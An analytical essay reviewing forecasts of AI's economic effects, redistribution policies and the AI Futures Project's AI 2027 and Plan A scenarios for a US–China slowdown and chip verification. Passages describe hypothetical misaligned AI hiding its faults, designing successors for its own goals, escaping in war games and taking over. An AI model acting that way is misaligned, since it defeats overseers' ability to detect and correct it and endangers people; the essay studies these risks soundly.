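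Kapoor and Narayanan therefore tested the kind of work that might hold research back. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The team reports in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) that the agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after weak tests on poor data, and stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. They also responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The result shows a weakness in 2026's agents that may not last long at the current rate of improvement.

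If it does not last, the claim about slow adoption would weaken least. Drug trials would still take time, and legislatures would still move slowly, though AI could design better trials and increase the losses from delay. The argument for resilience would also hold, but defenders would have less time. If AI improved twice as fast, a six-month lead for closed models would cover as much progress as a year's lead did before. The claim about control would weaken most, because it assumes that humans and simpler AI systems can keep up with the systems they supervise. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, since many limits on AI lie outside the technology. In a footnote, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

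### Which tasks AI can do

Economists disagree about AI's future mainly because they disagree about how much human work it can do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios include growth of up to 18% a year. The article's figure of a 25-fold difference compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate, and the difference per year is about 250-fold.

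Acemoglu divides tasks into easy and hard. An easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a cough or teaching a class is hard because the right action depends on context and nobody can tell right away whether it worked. Acemoglu argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. He concludes that AI affects at most about 5% of output and that the workers it displaces move into hard jobs, where it helps little.

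Acemoglu's estimate of the productivity gain is roughly the share of output that AI affects times the average cost saving on that output. A 0.71% gain from 5% of output therefore implies a saving of about 14%. If AI affected half of output with the same saving, the gain would be about 7% over the decade, which is ten times Acemoglu's figure but still far from explosive growth.

Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale along which AI keeps advancing. If AI eventually does almost everything, including research, the economy is no longer short of workers or ideas, and growth can lead to faster growth. Suppose an economy of 100 would grow by 2% a year without AI. After ten years it would reach about 122, or about 123 with Acemoglu's gain. If it grew by 18% a year instead, it would reach 523. A government could manage Acemoglu's future with modest changes to training and benefits, but Korinek's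 might require it to rethink how people earn a living.

The two predictions differ about wages. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' pay does not, AI is probably limited to easy tasks. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is progressing to harder ones. In May 2026, AI Frontiers found that the gaps were not shrinking, which supported Acemoglu's prediction, but wages can respond only after firms adopt AI. METR's judgement tasks may provide earlier evidence, since designing a useful test of AI is hard in Acemoglu's sense.

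## The view that growth is likely but policy decides who gains

Economists who agree about how much work AI can do may still disagree about who will receive the extra income. Some expect growth under almost any policy but think most people will share in it only if governments act. They are almost unconditionally optimistic about growth but only conditionally optimistic about living standards.

### How AI changes wages and profits

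In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published a detailed model of these effects in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). The model divides the economy's work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Each time a firm needs a task done, it uses a worker or capital, whichever costs less. Capital includes AI and the computers that run it.

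Suppose a firm pays a lawyer $100 to review a contract, and an AI system can do it for $60. The firm switches and saves $40, but the lawyer loses $100. If the AI system cost $95, the firm would save only $5 and the lawyer would still lose $100. Economists call the second case "so-so automation" because workers lose as much income as they would to a far more productive technology, while output rises little.

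AI can also leave the task with the worker and help them do it faster. In the model, this lowers the price, so customers buy more, which uses up half of the time saved. The firm no longer needs the other half, so some people can lose their jobs even when AI helps workers do their tasks.

Korinek and colleagues estimate the total gain in productivity much as Acemoglu does, from the share of output that AI affects and the saving on it. In their middle scenario for 2030, the labour share starts at 60%, AI can affect 30% of workers' tasks, and people use it for those tasks 40% of the time. Each use raises productivity on the task by 57%, which is 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. The total gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The formula does not distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them, a difference that mainly affects who receives the gain.

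The division of the gains also depends on how quickly the economy can add capital. If companies can easily build more data centres, competition pushes the return on them back to normal, and workers receive the gains through higher wages. But if chips and power are scarce, their owners can charge more and keep much of the gains.

Displaced workers then have to find other jobs. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups, and AI directly affects only those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up 62% of workers. Pay in these occupations falls slowly, so firms lay people off. Laid-off workers can look for work in the other group, such as construction, but they are much less likely to get it. In normal times, only about one in seven people who find a job switches groups. Switching is harder still in the two harsher scenarios, since many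 people would be looking at the same time for jobs that employers have not yet created.

### Three scenarios for 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for 2026. By 2030, AI performs 4% of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, which is nearly half of all cognitive work. The extreme scenario also assumes that AI replaces the worker in 90% of its uses and creates no new tasks for people. Korinek and colleagues calculate these results for 2030:

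| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
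| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Suppose the 2030 economy would produce 100 without AI, with about 37 going to cognitive workers, 23 to other workers and 40 to owners of capital. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn about 26 with AI, other workers 34 and owners of capital 73. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, and owners of capital receive all the growth.

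Restoring cognitive workers' income would cost about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined, the main American programmes for pensions and older people's healthcare. Owners of capital could pay all of it and still have 50% more than they would without AI. But Korinek and colleagues point out that no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. When Chinese imports eliminated jobs in some American regions, most of the people who lost out received no compensation.

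Compensation can be harder to afford when AI is less impressive. In one variation, AI spreads as it does in the substantial scenario but mostly replaces workers, creates no new tasks for them and runs on scarce capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, and protecting cognitive workers' income would use up 84% of that gain.

The results also depend heavily on two assumptions that have little to do with AI: how readily capital expands and how quickly pay adjusts. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 9% below its level without AI if capital is slow to expand, and 30% above it if investors supply unlimited capital at the usual return. With fully flexible pay, cognitive workers mostly keep their jobs but earn 42% less than they would without AI. With very rigid pay, they earn slightly more, but 24% of them are unemployed.

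Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They leave out catastrophic risk, politics, recessions and financial crises, so the results describe what would happen if AI stayed under control and governments did nothing unusual. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is why workers outside offices do so well. In the model, laid-off workers don't cut their spending in ways that put others out of work, and those who change occupation immediately earn the full wage of the new one. In reality, displaced workers who find new jobs typically lose 10–20% of their pay. These omissions make the outlook for workers too favourable. The model also understates growth, because faster research in it does not lead to better AI.

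The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Entering the median answers into the model gives results close to the substantial scenario. These answers are only expectations, so they can't establish which scenario is right. Current statistics can't either, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

### Assistive tools or autonomous agents

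Korinek and colleagues assume a certain amount of automation in each scenario, but *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats the amount as something policy could decide. It compares a "Tool World", where AI helps people but never replaces them, with an "Agent World", where AI systems can do anyone's job, including research, and companies can create more of them by buying computing power. The same technology could therefore lead to either world, depending on whether there is a rule against autonomous AI.

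Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario from 2025 to 2045. Growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% with AI tools and 5.8% with AI agents. By 2045, the economy with agents is, on average, 3.55 times as large as the one with tools.

A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average. The median growth rate with agents is 4.6%, and an economy that grows at 4.6% for 20 years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2%. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce. The result depends most on how many agents can run on a given amount of computing power, and Sytsma found no direct evidence on this.

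Much of the gap also follows from the definitions, because the number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. Sytsma defines Tool World as one where AI is never allowed, or never able, to replace people fully. The difference matters for policy because a ban reduces growth only if AI could otherwise have replaced people fully. Agent World also assumes that developers have solved misalignment and that the economy adjusts smoothly. Even so, Sytsma estimates that the ban would be worth its cost up to 2045 if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

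A fairer distribution could be one of those benefits, but Sytsma does not model it. Labour earns 65% of income in both worlds, but in Agent World that share includes the AI agents' earnings, which would normally go to their owners. If agents did as much work as people, human workers would receive half of the 65%. Because Agent World's economy is 3.55 times as large, they would still earn nearly 1.8 times as much in total as in Tool World. But if agents did nine times as much work as people, human workers would earn only about a third of what they would in Tool World. A government that allowed agents could make everyone better off in either case, but in the second it would have to redistribute a great deal.

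### Why capital could receive almost all income

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses history to explain the long-run danger. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and labour was plentiful. Whenever output rose, the population grew until workers earned just enough to survive. In the industrial age, technology and machinery grew much faster than the population, so labour became the scarce resource, and both output and pay rose about 20-fold in advanced countries. If machines can do everything people can, companies will be able to manufacture substitutes for workers, and labour will stop being scarce.

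Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask what would be scarce instead. In their model, production needs both physical capital, such as machines, robots and chips, and thinking to direct it. Neither is much use without the other. People and AI can both do the thinking.

As long as people must do some essential tasks, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce. Workers may lose income at first, but as AI becomes abundant, spending shifts towards the work that only people can do, so workers keep a substantial share of income in the long run.

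The result changes once AI can do every essential task, which is how Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI. Hardware then becomes the limit on production, because AI can replace people and companies can copy AI software onto any suitable hardware. Hardware owners can charge everyone who needs it, and their share of income rises towards 100%. This is a long-run result with no date attached, and it doesn't hold if even one essential task still requires people.

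Such a shift would increase inequality even if nobody's shareholdings changed. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues report that in the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for ownership of listed shares. Wages are spread fairly widely among people because everyone has one brain to work with, while there is no limit to how much capital a person can own.

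### What each redistributive measure would do

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Its effect on inequality depends largely on who pays for it. If one person earns $10,000 and another $100,000, a payment of $10,000 to each leaves the gap at $90,000, although the richer person now has 5.5 times as much instead of ten times. Funding the payment with a tax on capital would narrow the gap too. The payment would have to rise with capital income, because a fixed sum would soon be trivial in a fast-growing economy.

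Universal basic capital gives everyone shares, for example through a public fund that receives part of the stock of large companies. Payments then rise with profits, without further votes in parliament. Growiec and colleagues favour this measure because, of those they consider, only this one changes who owns capital. They add that people must not be able to trade these shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. This restriction would also prevent people from using their shares to start a business or pay for an emergency.

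Growiec and colleagues compare several ways to fund a basic income:

- A tax on capital, including computing power and robots, reaches the income that will grow most. A very high rate could spread income as evenly as equal ownership would, but the owners would have reasons to hide profits, move them abroad and lobby for smaller payments.
- Permits to build robots or computing power, which the AI Futures Project proposes, work much like a capital tax. They are harder to evade because companies buy them before building anything.
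- A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, could reduce inequality while a few companies earn large profits from software. It would raise less and less if the income moved to hardware.
- Taxes on land and energy are hard to avoid, since nobody can move land abroad and meters already record electricity use. But natural resources earn less than 5% of income.
- A consumption tax does not discourage saving, which makes it useful during the transition. It takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend more of what they earn, and it would miss most of the economy if AI systems used the bulk of output to build more AI.

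In their comparison, Growiec and colleagues separate measures that would work for a few years from those that would still work after full automation. A government could sensibly begin with a consumption or token tax, but in a fully automated economy it would need a claim on hardware. None of these measures would help if AI systems took control of the capital themselves, a case the comparison excludes. A country that imports its AI would also have less to tax, because much of the profit would go abroad.

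### Steering AI towards workers

Redistribution leaves the technology as it is and transfers income afterwards. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, want governments to influence what companies build. They favour AI that extends people's judgement, helps them learn skills and creates new tasks for them. Companies now mostly use AI to do existing work faster, more cheaply or with fewer people, according to the business school MIT Sloan.

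Acemoglu and colleagues think markets provide too little of the AI they favour. They argue that employers and developers have poor incentives to create it, earlier investment in automation makes further automation easier, and many people in the industry believe in automation for its own sake. Their remedies include public investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition law and property rights for workers in their own expertise.

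Taxes are the clearest example. An American company can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once, but it faces many restrictions on deducting the cost of training staff. A company may therefore choose AI even when training would be the better investment. In Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of policy ideas, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center proposes letting companies deduct all job-related training immediately.

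Some historical evidence supports the idea that technology can take different directions. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that between 1947 and 1987, new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones. Between 1987 and 2017, new tasks appeared only about half as fast as machines took over old ones. Automation therefore need not reduce the work available to people, although the figures don't show that policy caused the change or could reverse it.

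In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans shares the goal of a more equal distribution but objects that nobody has said clearly what "pro-worker AI" is. The term is hard to define because the same tool can help one worker and hurt another, as when an AI system lets a novice do an expert's work. Research by Autor and Thompson, which Korinek and colleagues cite, finds that automating the simple parts of a job raises pay for those who still do it, while automating the expert parts lowers it.

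*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, adds that officials can't plan how technology affects jobs because millions of business decisions shape the result. Both objections are strong against a government that tries to pick the right products, but weaker against equal tax treatment for training and machines, which doesn't require officials to predict anything.

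Steering AI toward helping workers rather than replacing them could sacrifice little productivity. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, the two kinds of AI raise productivity equally if they save the same amount on a task. GDP would be somewhat lower with AI that helps workers, because automation attracts more investment, but workers would keep more of it. The savings may well differ, though, and if AI became better and cheaper than people at everything, employers would have to give up output to keep people involved.

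### Measures tied to the unemployment rate

In its Economic Policy Framework, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes what the American government should do at three levels of unemployment. The government would start by improving economic statistics, requiring AI companies to report how customers use their products, and modernising the systems that pay unemployment benefits, many of which were overwhelmed during the pandemic.

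If unemployment is about 5%, which is close to normal, Anthropic proposes helping people change jobs through training grants, easier recognition of occupational licences between states, and tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles. Wage insurance would temporarily top up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short programmes connected to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. An American study found that wage insurance paid for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

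Anthropic would also give every American an investment account at this stage, before they need it, because investments take time to grow. The accounts could hold shares in AI companies. This is a modest form of universal basic capital, and Anthropic accepts that it would do little for people who lose their jobs soon.

At about 10%, the priority becomes unemployment insurance, which would be extended automatically in every state. People whose benefits had run out would receive monthly payments for basic needs. Anthropic would also support rules that slow how quickly companies displace workers, provided they apply to all firms, since a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals.

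If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, benefits would last longer still and gradually move towards the same amount for everyone. The government would need new taxes, perhaps on capital gains, consumption or AI use. It could distribute the money as a basic income, or use a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) to buy stakes in AI and share the returns. It could also pay more people to do work such as teaching and care. Anthropic lists these as possibilities but does not yet recommend any particular tax or payment for this stage.

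The unemployment rate could be a poor trigger for government action. If pay is fully flexible in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would without AI, yet total unemployment is only 3.1%, which is below normal. A government that looked only at unemployment would see no reason to act. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labour's share of income and how many people are in the labour force, but it sets no thresholds for them.

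Existing proposals are also very small compared with what the worst case would require. Anthropic's 2025 collection includes a proposed programme for workers displaced by automation, which would start at about $700 million a year and could expand. A transfer of 9% of American GDP would be more than 3,000 times as large. Expanding a programme that much in a few years would be a political decision, whatever formula the law contained.

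Anthropic has a financial interest in these policies. It sells the technology that may displace workers, and it does better if governments respond with payments than if they restrict its sales. Accounts that held AI shares would give millions of voters a reason to want AI companies to be profitable. In the 2025 collection, Anthropic also called for faster permits for the data centres it needs.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that other proposals, such as taxes on tokens or computing, would directly reduce its revenue and profit, but said they deserved serious study. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company said it was willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme. That is substantial for research, but a promise to pay a fair share of taxes means little until a government sets the rate. Anthropic's financial interest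 is a reason to check the assumptions of the Anthropic Institute's model, which anyone can change in an online version.

### Objections to sharing the gains

Critics worry that people will stop working if the government pays them anyway. Growiec and colleagues report that trials of basic income have generally found only small effects on how much people work. Anthropic cites evidence that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage job searches in the Great Recession and the pandemic. No country has introduced a permanent universal basic income, though, and people may behave differently if they know the payments will last for life. The objection also matters less as AI improves, because the economy loses little when somebody stops doing a job that machines can do equally well.

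Preserving the incentive to invest is harder. Korinek and colleagues find that workers do best when capital expands easily, so a heavy tax on capital that discouraged investment could lower the wages it was supposed to supplement. This is a reason to prefer consumption taxes and broad share ownership in the early years, while most people still live on wages. Once wages are a tiny part of income, protecting them is no longer a good reason to leave capital untaxed.

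Owners may also move their capital abroad. International agreement on taxes would be the most complete answer, but a country acting alone can still tax land, which cannot be moved. It can also tax companies according to how much they sell to its residents, so that moving the head office would not lower their tax.

A deeper objection is that people who live on government payments depend on whoever controls the government. Workers today can strike or change employers, and governments need the taxes they pay. If the economy no longer needs their work, they lose much of this power, and a government could cut their income without damaging production. Owning shares would protect people better than payments set in a yearly budget, because the income would come from their own property. But a government can also change property law, especially for shares that people are not allowed to sell. Without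 redistribution, though, people who have no capital would depend on the goodwill of those who do.

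## The view that a negotiated slowdown decides the outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think people will probably lose control of AI if companies and countries keep racing towards superintelligence, but that a deal between the United States and China could prevent it. They set out the danger and the deal in two long scenarios. Economists who ask who will gain from AI usually assume instead that people stay in control of it.

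### Two endings from one decision

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how superhuman AI would arrive. In their story, a leading American company uses AI to automate its own research while a Chinese rival is a few months behind. The company's newest system shows signs of misalignment, and a small oversight committee has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears that China will catch up. The AI designs successors that serve its own goals, officials hand it more and more responsibility, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee stops using the system, and researchers build new ones whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but the few people who control the superintelligence hold enormous power.

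Everything before the committee's decision is the same in both endings, so within the story that decision separates survival from extinction. This illustrates how policy could matter, but it isn't evidence that policy would, because the writers also chose how hard the misaligned AI would be to replace. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful path from similar premises. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

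A country that slows down alone can delay only as long as its lead lasts. The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, includes several plans with this limit. Under Plan D, the United States races as fast as it can. Under Plan C, it uses its lead for safety, which allows rules that delay development by a few months at most. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI to gain a little more time. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. A clever misaligned system could hide its faults until it was too late to fix them, and developers might have to stop and start again several times. Plan A therefore requires an agreement with China.

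### What the countries would agree to

In *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029. The group recommends the deal, but most of the rest of the scenario is a prediction of what would follow. According to Lawfare, the group calls this way of testing a policy "scenario scrutiny".

Kokotajlo explained the deal's four principles in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

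- Buy time. Governments forbid intelligence explosions, so AI keeps improving at something like its historical pace.
- Make research transparent. Data centres that train AI publish their activity, including the methods they use and the values they try to instil. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Companies in many countries reach similar levels, so no company or government gains an overwhelming lead.
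- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

The principles support one another. For example, published research helps other companies catch up, and a six-month lead confers less power when progress is slower. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

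His co-authors were less committed to full transparency, and some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo replies that an auditor who visits once a month leaves a company a month to misbehave, and that a company could persuade a few officials that dangerous work was harmless. If everyone can see the research, rival companies have a reason to point out the danger. He also thinks transparency is probably the part of the plan governments are least likely to adopt.

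### Finding the chips and inspecting the data centres

The United States and China would not need to trust each other if each could check what the other was doing. *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote part of its successor, explains how this could work. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both governments could send inspectors there and allow sales only to licensed customers.

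The countries would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records would help inspectors trace the rest. The group estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. The countries would move these chips to licensed sites, where monitoring devices and inspectors from the other side could check how companies used them.

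Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Countries could start before the technology is ready by switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm that they are cold, but the chips would then do no useful work. In the scenario, governments stop new training for about six months while they adapt existing data centres so they can serve customers but not train powerful models.

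The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to make progress reversible. New American chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Countries could also build new data centres abroad, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A rival could then disable them without firing missiles at American or Chinese soil.

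### A rising ceiling, then a pause

Companies would still train the models, but the American and Chinese governments would cap the models' capabilities and raise the cap at the same rate in both countries. Each government would regulate its own companies. American officials would learn of Chinese companies' methods from published research, and if a method frightened them, they could ask China to stop it. They might threaten tariffs if China refused, and would destroy chips only as a last resort.

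In the mid-2030s, the countries would stop raising the ceiling once AI matched top human experts in almost every field. The group chose this level because it thinks people could still control such systems, and the systems could already do most useful work. AI systems from different companies would monitor one another inside secure data centres, while specialist teams looked for weaknesses. Researchers would use the pause to make the systems honest, then have vast numbers of them work on aligning superintelligence. If that problem remained unsolved, the pause could continue.

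The economy would keep growing during the pause because companies could still make more copies of the AI. In the scenario, American output grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, and governments use tradable permits for chips and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37.

The permits help pay for a citizens' dividend, a regular payment to every American, with smaller payments to people abroad. Alexander says the dividend starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubles every year grows only fourfold. The amounts are adjusted for extreme falls in prices, and the dividend is tied to the supply of computing power, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to what people could buy.

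By 2040, researchers in the scenario trust the AI systems enough to give them the final say over a few powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans still make ordinary policy. The systems then build superintelligence, but Alexander says they start so soon partly for the sake of the story. He thinks people should let the systems wait until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

### Why going too slowly is also dangerous

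Alexander gives several reasons to prefer a delay of ten years to one of 50, even if slowing down makes AI safer. The most important is that agreements break down. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Plan A requires a deal that lasts more than a decade, which the nuclear treaties did and the Iran deal did not. These two precedents show that such agreements vary widely in how long they last, though they can't establish how long an AI deal would last. A war that had little to do with the weapons New START limited also weakened that treaty, and a conflict over Taiwan could do the same to an AI deal.

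Kokotajlo suggests that an AI deal could last longer than a nuclear arms deal because each side would have a selfish reason to hold back. A country's own AI might turn on it, while its own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. He prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated daily while still spying on each other. That alliance formed quickly once Hitler invaded the Soviet Union, but it needed an enemy both governments already recognised.

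Delay also gives cheaters more time to develop AI in secret. If a country hid 1.5% of its chips, the group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. But 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate, even 1.5% of the total equals all the capacity that existed three and a half years earlier.

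Chips and algorithms keep improving during a slowdown. Training a dangerous model may take a city-sized data centre today but only a university's computers later. Inspectors could then miss the training, and governments could stop it only with much more intrusive surveillance. Waiting also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Alexander thinks that, because of these dangers, a delay should last decades at most.

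All these arguments depend on people using the time well. If alignment takes 40 years, a deal that can last only 15 will fail however carefully governments manage the slowdown. Kokotajlo isn't sure a decade would be enough, and thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. His hope depends on getting trustworthy AIs early enough for them to do most of the research.

### Combining the group's probabilities

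The group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and he compares going ahead to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

For a world that keeps racing, he told 80,000 Hours only that loss of control is more likely than not. Suppose the risk without a deal is 70%, slightly below the 75% that Gan took from the group for development at full speed. The formula for combining conditional risks then gives:

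- with a 5% chance of a deal, 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 70% ≈ 67%
- with a 20% chance of a deal, 0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 70% = 59%

If the risk without a deal is only 50%, the results are about 48% and 43%. In every case, the chance of a catastrophe is close to even or higher. If the risk without a deal is 70%, a deal lowers it by 55 percentage points. Campaigners who raised the chance of a deal from 5% to 20% would then lower the overall risk by about 8 points, a large gain that would still leave the world in great danger.

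The calculation assigns the same risk to every future without a deal, though strict American rules or a complete shutdown might make some of them much safer. It also mixes slightly different outcomes, since a catastrophe under the deal could happen without loss of control. For example, a president could use obedient AI to become a dictator.

Around 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, give the group some evidence about how such a deal might go. In most, the scenario began a few months before AI research was automated. In many, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually too late, after an AI had escaped or done something equally alarming.

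Results were much better on average in the ten or so games that assumed the countries had already agreed on something like Plan A. But in roughly two of these, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. These games are useful for finding ways a deal could fail, but they provide little evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned.

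Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely early on, while they still had much to learn. His second-greatest worry is that the deal would break down. Most objections to the plan concern who would hold power under it, whether countries could cheat, or what would happen if it collapsed.

### Who would control AI research

Kokotajlo says each country would keep its own regulator under the plan, and he is most frustrated by the misunderstanding that the group wants a global one. He also argues that the plan would make dictatorship less likely, because public research would make it hard for a president or chief executive to give AI secret loyalties, and no one could suddenly gain an unmatched AI army if no one could start an intelligence explosion.

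This is a better reply to the objection about a single world authority than to a broader worry about state power. The American and Chinese governments would still decide who may buy advanced chips and how capable AI may become. Other countries would join as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Two governments are less dangerous than one, but people elsewhere would have little say over a technology that could replace most of their work.

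A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private companies would keep their role. A government that believed superintelligence was coming might take over the AI companies, which American law could allow. The plan relies on many independent companies to protect against concentrated power, so a takeover would make that protection much weaker.

Other critics want more control over research. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that published research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to forbid researchers from sharing advances. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. Plan A is meant to slow the improvement of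 algorithms, but if someone discovered a very efficient one anyway, full transparency would spread it around the world at once.

### Whether countries could cheat

Verification looks more feasible for large data centres than for AI in general. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to check international agreements on AI, and argues that near-term research and policy could make checking cheaper and ease security concerns. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons. Plan A mostly avoids these obstacles by focusing on the computing power that companies use for training.

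A country might be unable to prove that it was complying even if it wanted to. American export controls have encouraged smuggling, so the Chinese government may not know where all its chips are. American officials might then assume that China was hiding the missing ones. Kokotajlo therefore wants the United States to either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

The group worked out how China might use smuggled chips to run a secret project under a hydroelectric power station. But its members acknowledge in *Additional research for Plan A* that their intuitions about secret projects differed while they were writing and that substantial uncertainty remains.

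Kokotajlo argues that if a secret project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, open projects with nearly all of them could probably do it in a few months. Sceptics who fear the secret project should therefore fear the present race even more. That is a good reply to people who would rather do nothing, but it doesn't make cheating easier to detect. If very little computing power is enough, a deal is less reliable, even though the race it would slow is more dangerous.

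### Extra chips if the deal collapses

Plan A lets countries keep building data centres while limiting their use for making AI smarter. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this creates "dry tinder". If the deal ended with the new chips still intact, developers could race much faster than before it. In the worst case, the deal would cause an intelligence explosion that a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented.

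The group answers that the countries would destroy the new chips, but they may not be willing to. A country that destroys its rival's data centres must expect the same in return, at a time when much of its economy depends on them. Unlike a country under nuclear attack, which has little reason not to retaliate, one that sees a rival break an AI deal could decide to protect its economy and hope for the best. Kokotajlo concedes that this could happen if the rival's AI seemed probably safe. He still considers that outcome better than racing now, because people would have had several more years to study alignment.

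Davidson would restrict new chips and let algorithms improve. If such a deal collapsed, countries would need time to build more data centres. A contributor to *AI 2040* favours a similar version and thinks it could gain 15–30 years in many cases. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's plan reasonable, but prefers the *AI 2040* plan because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. With spare computing power, developers could also choose a safer kind of AI that needed ten times as much.

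The choice depends largely on which half of the deal would fail first. Extra chips are useful if governments can control them, but people who expect a new president to abandon the deal should prefer a world with fewer chips.

### Whether the growth figures are believable

Even the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues has growth of only 15.4% a year in 2030, so 85% sounds absurd to many readers. Kokotajlo argues that AI and robots would act like a new population of workers that could double once or twice a year, far faster than the human population grows. At first there would be too few of them to affect total output much. Once they did most of the work, the whole economy would grow almost as fast as their population.

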